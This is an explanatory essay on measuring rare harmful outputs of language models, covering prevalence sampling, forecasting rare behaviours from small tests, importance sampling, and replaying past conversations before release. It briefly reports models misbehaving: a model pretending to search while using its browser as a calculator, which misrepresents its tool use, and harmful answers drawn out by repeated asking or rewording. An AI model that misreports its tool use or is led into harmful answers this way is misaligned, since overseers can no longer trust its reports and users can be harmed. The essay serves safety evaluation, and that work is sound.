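A company can read fewer items without distorting its estimate if it samples suspicious items more often and then corrects for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does this every day. Like Meta, Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. It is more likely to sample items that a classifier scores as risky, and it gives those items less weight in the calculation, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.

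The score affects only which items get checked, not whether they count as violations, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But if a harmful item with a very low score is sampled, it carries a very large weight, and that one item may make the day's estimate jump.

Pinterest also has an AI model label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that its decisions are about as good, but they show how even a small error rate distorts a rare count:

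measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

When a model labels the items, r is the share of violations it recognises and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations. If the true share of violations is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent and f is 0.1 percent, the measured share is 0.19 percent, almost double the true share. Anyone who knows r and f can correct this by calculating (measured share − f)/(r − f).

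At one violation in a million, the same model would produce over a thousand false labels for every true one. Correcting for them would require knowing the false-positive rate f to within less than one in a million, and people would have to check more than a billion harmless items to measure it that precisely. An AI labeller therefore greatly reduces the human reading needed to measure moderately rare harms, but for the rarest ones people would still have to read a great deal to check the labeller.

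### Forecasting from a small test

A company can test a model before releasing it, but once released, the model will handle far more requests than any test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a model's ability to answer the same question differently each time. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas might still answer on one of the next 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a question produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability measures how near the model came to failing, while a single refusal only shows that the probability isn't close to 1.

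The researchers rank the test questions by elicitation probability and look at how it rises towards the top of the list. Suppose a company tests 1,000 questions. The tenth worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst has one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top hundredth of the questions and the top thousandth. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect it to shrink by a third again each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 questions, or one chance in 460, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or one in 60. This example uses only two points, but the researchers fit a line to the ten worst questions.

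To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small batches with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all batch sizes, the method underestimated the worst question 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. The average error in this broader comparison was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly.

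A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can tell a company whether to expect trouble, but not how many reviewers to hire. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, and the test questions came from the same source as the ones being predicted. Jones and colleagues think the trend should hold over the millionfold step from 1,000 questions to a billion, but this is hard to check, and attackers change their questions when the old ones stop working.

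### Making rare failures common

Estimating how likely a request is to elicit a harmful answer takes a lot of compute if the same question has to be asked thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why these estimates matter in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, but to 74 percent at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

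They then reduced the work with importance sampling, which resembles Pinterest's correction. They altered the model's internal calculations so that it gave harmful answers more readily, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have. It also relies on an AI judge, which can be wrong.

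The same study found that wording matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 28 percent. Testing one wording therefore shows little about how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a related method, which measures a failure at several settings that make it more common, then extrapolates back to the normal setting. The paper notes that 2,000 test runs typically contain no failure. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the failure rate is below 0.15 percent.

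### Replaying real conversations

Test questions may also differ from what people ask in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying old traffic. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. AI graders then count how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the company repeats the count on real traffic and compares the two counts.

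OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, did so in seven.

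For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that replaying was more accurate on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Replaying did better mainly when rates changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which they think they can fix.

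Replaying is also limited by sample size. With about 700,000 answers, the rule of three would give a limit of one in 230,000. The study's threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour was higher, at about one in 35,000, partly because the researchers assumed their automatic audit would reliably spot only something that appeared at least ten times. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, misbehaviour at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day.

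The replayed traffic also left out API requests, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it wouldn't have included the parcel company's job. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which its own employees used coding agents, with another model imitating the tools the agents called.

Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, where some of the worst failures occur.

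### Where a sample is enough

Small samples work well for measuring common errors. If the parcel company's job sends 5 percent of messages to the wrong queue, reading 400 random messages takes less than four hours and will usually give an estimate between 3 and 7 percent. Samples can also show trends. If the error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent between June and August, samples of 1,000 from each month will probably reveal the increase.

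A sample can uncover harm that no requester could see. In the example of the 10,000 landlords, the model puts applicants from one ethnic group in the top half 55 percent of the time. Someone who collected 100 of the rankings and knew each applicant's group would expect to find 275 people from the favoured group in the top half, compared with 250 without bias. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 times.

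Sampling fails when one event matters by itself. If one of a day's billion outputs could help someone kill many people, reviewers who read 10,000 at random have one chance in 100,000 of seeing it, and they would probably see it too late. OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages because a filter flagged them. A random sample of 10,000 in a billion would almost certainly have missed them.

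A sample also describes only the period it came from. Williams and colleagues' data covered four models that OpenAI deployed in about eight months, or one every two months. At that pace, the invented provider's reviewers would have to start again every two months, after reading 600,000 outputs. If all of those were harmless, the harm rate would be below one in 200,000, which still allows 5,000 seriously harmful outputs a day.

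Harmful outputs can also multiply faster than reviewers can find them. Suppose somebody discovers a new way round the provider's safeguards. It produces one harmful output on the first day, and the number doubles every day. Reviewers who read one output in 100,000 can expect to find their first case on the 17th day, when the trick produces 65,536 harmful outputs. Doubling the number of reviewers would bring the first find forward by only one day. If the filter detected the trick, reviewers could expect to find a case by the seventh day, but a trick that spreads this fast is probably one the filter can't detect.
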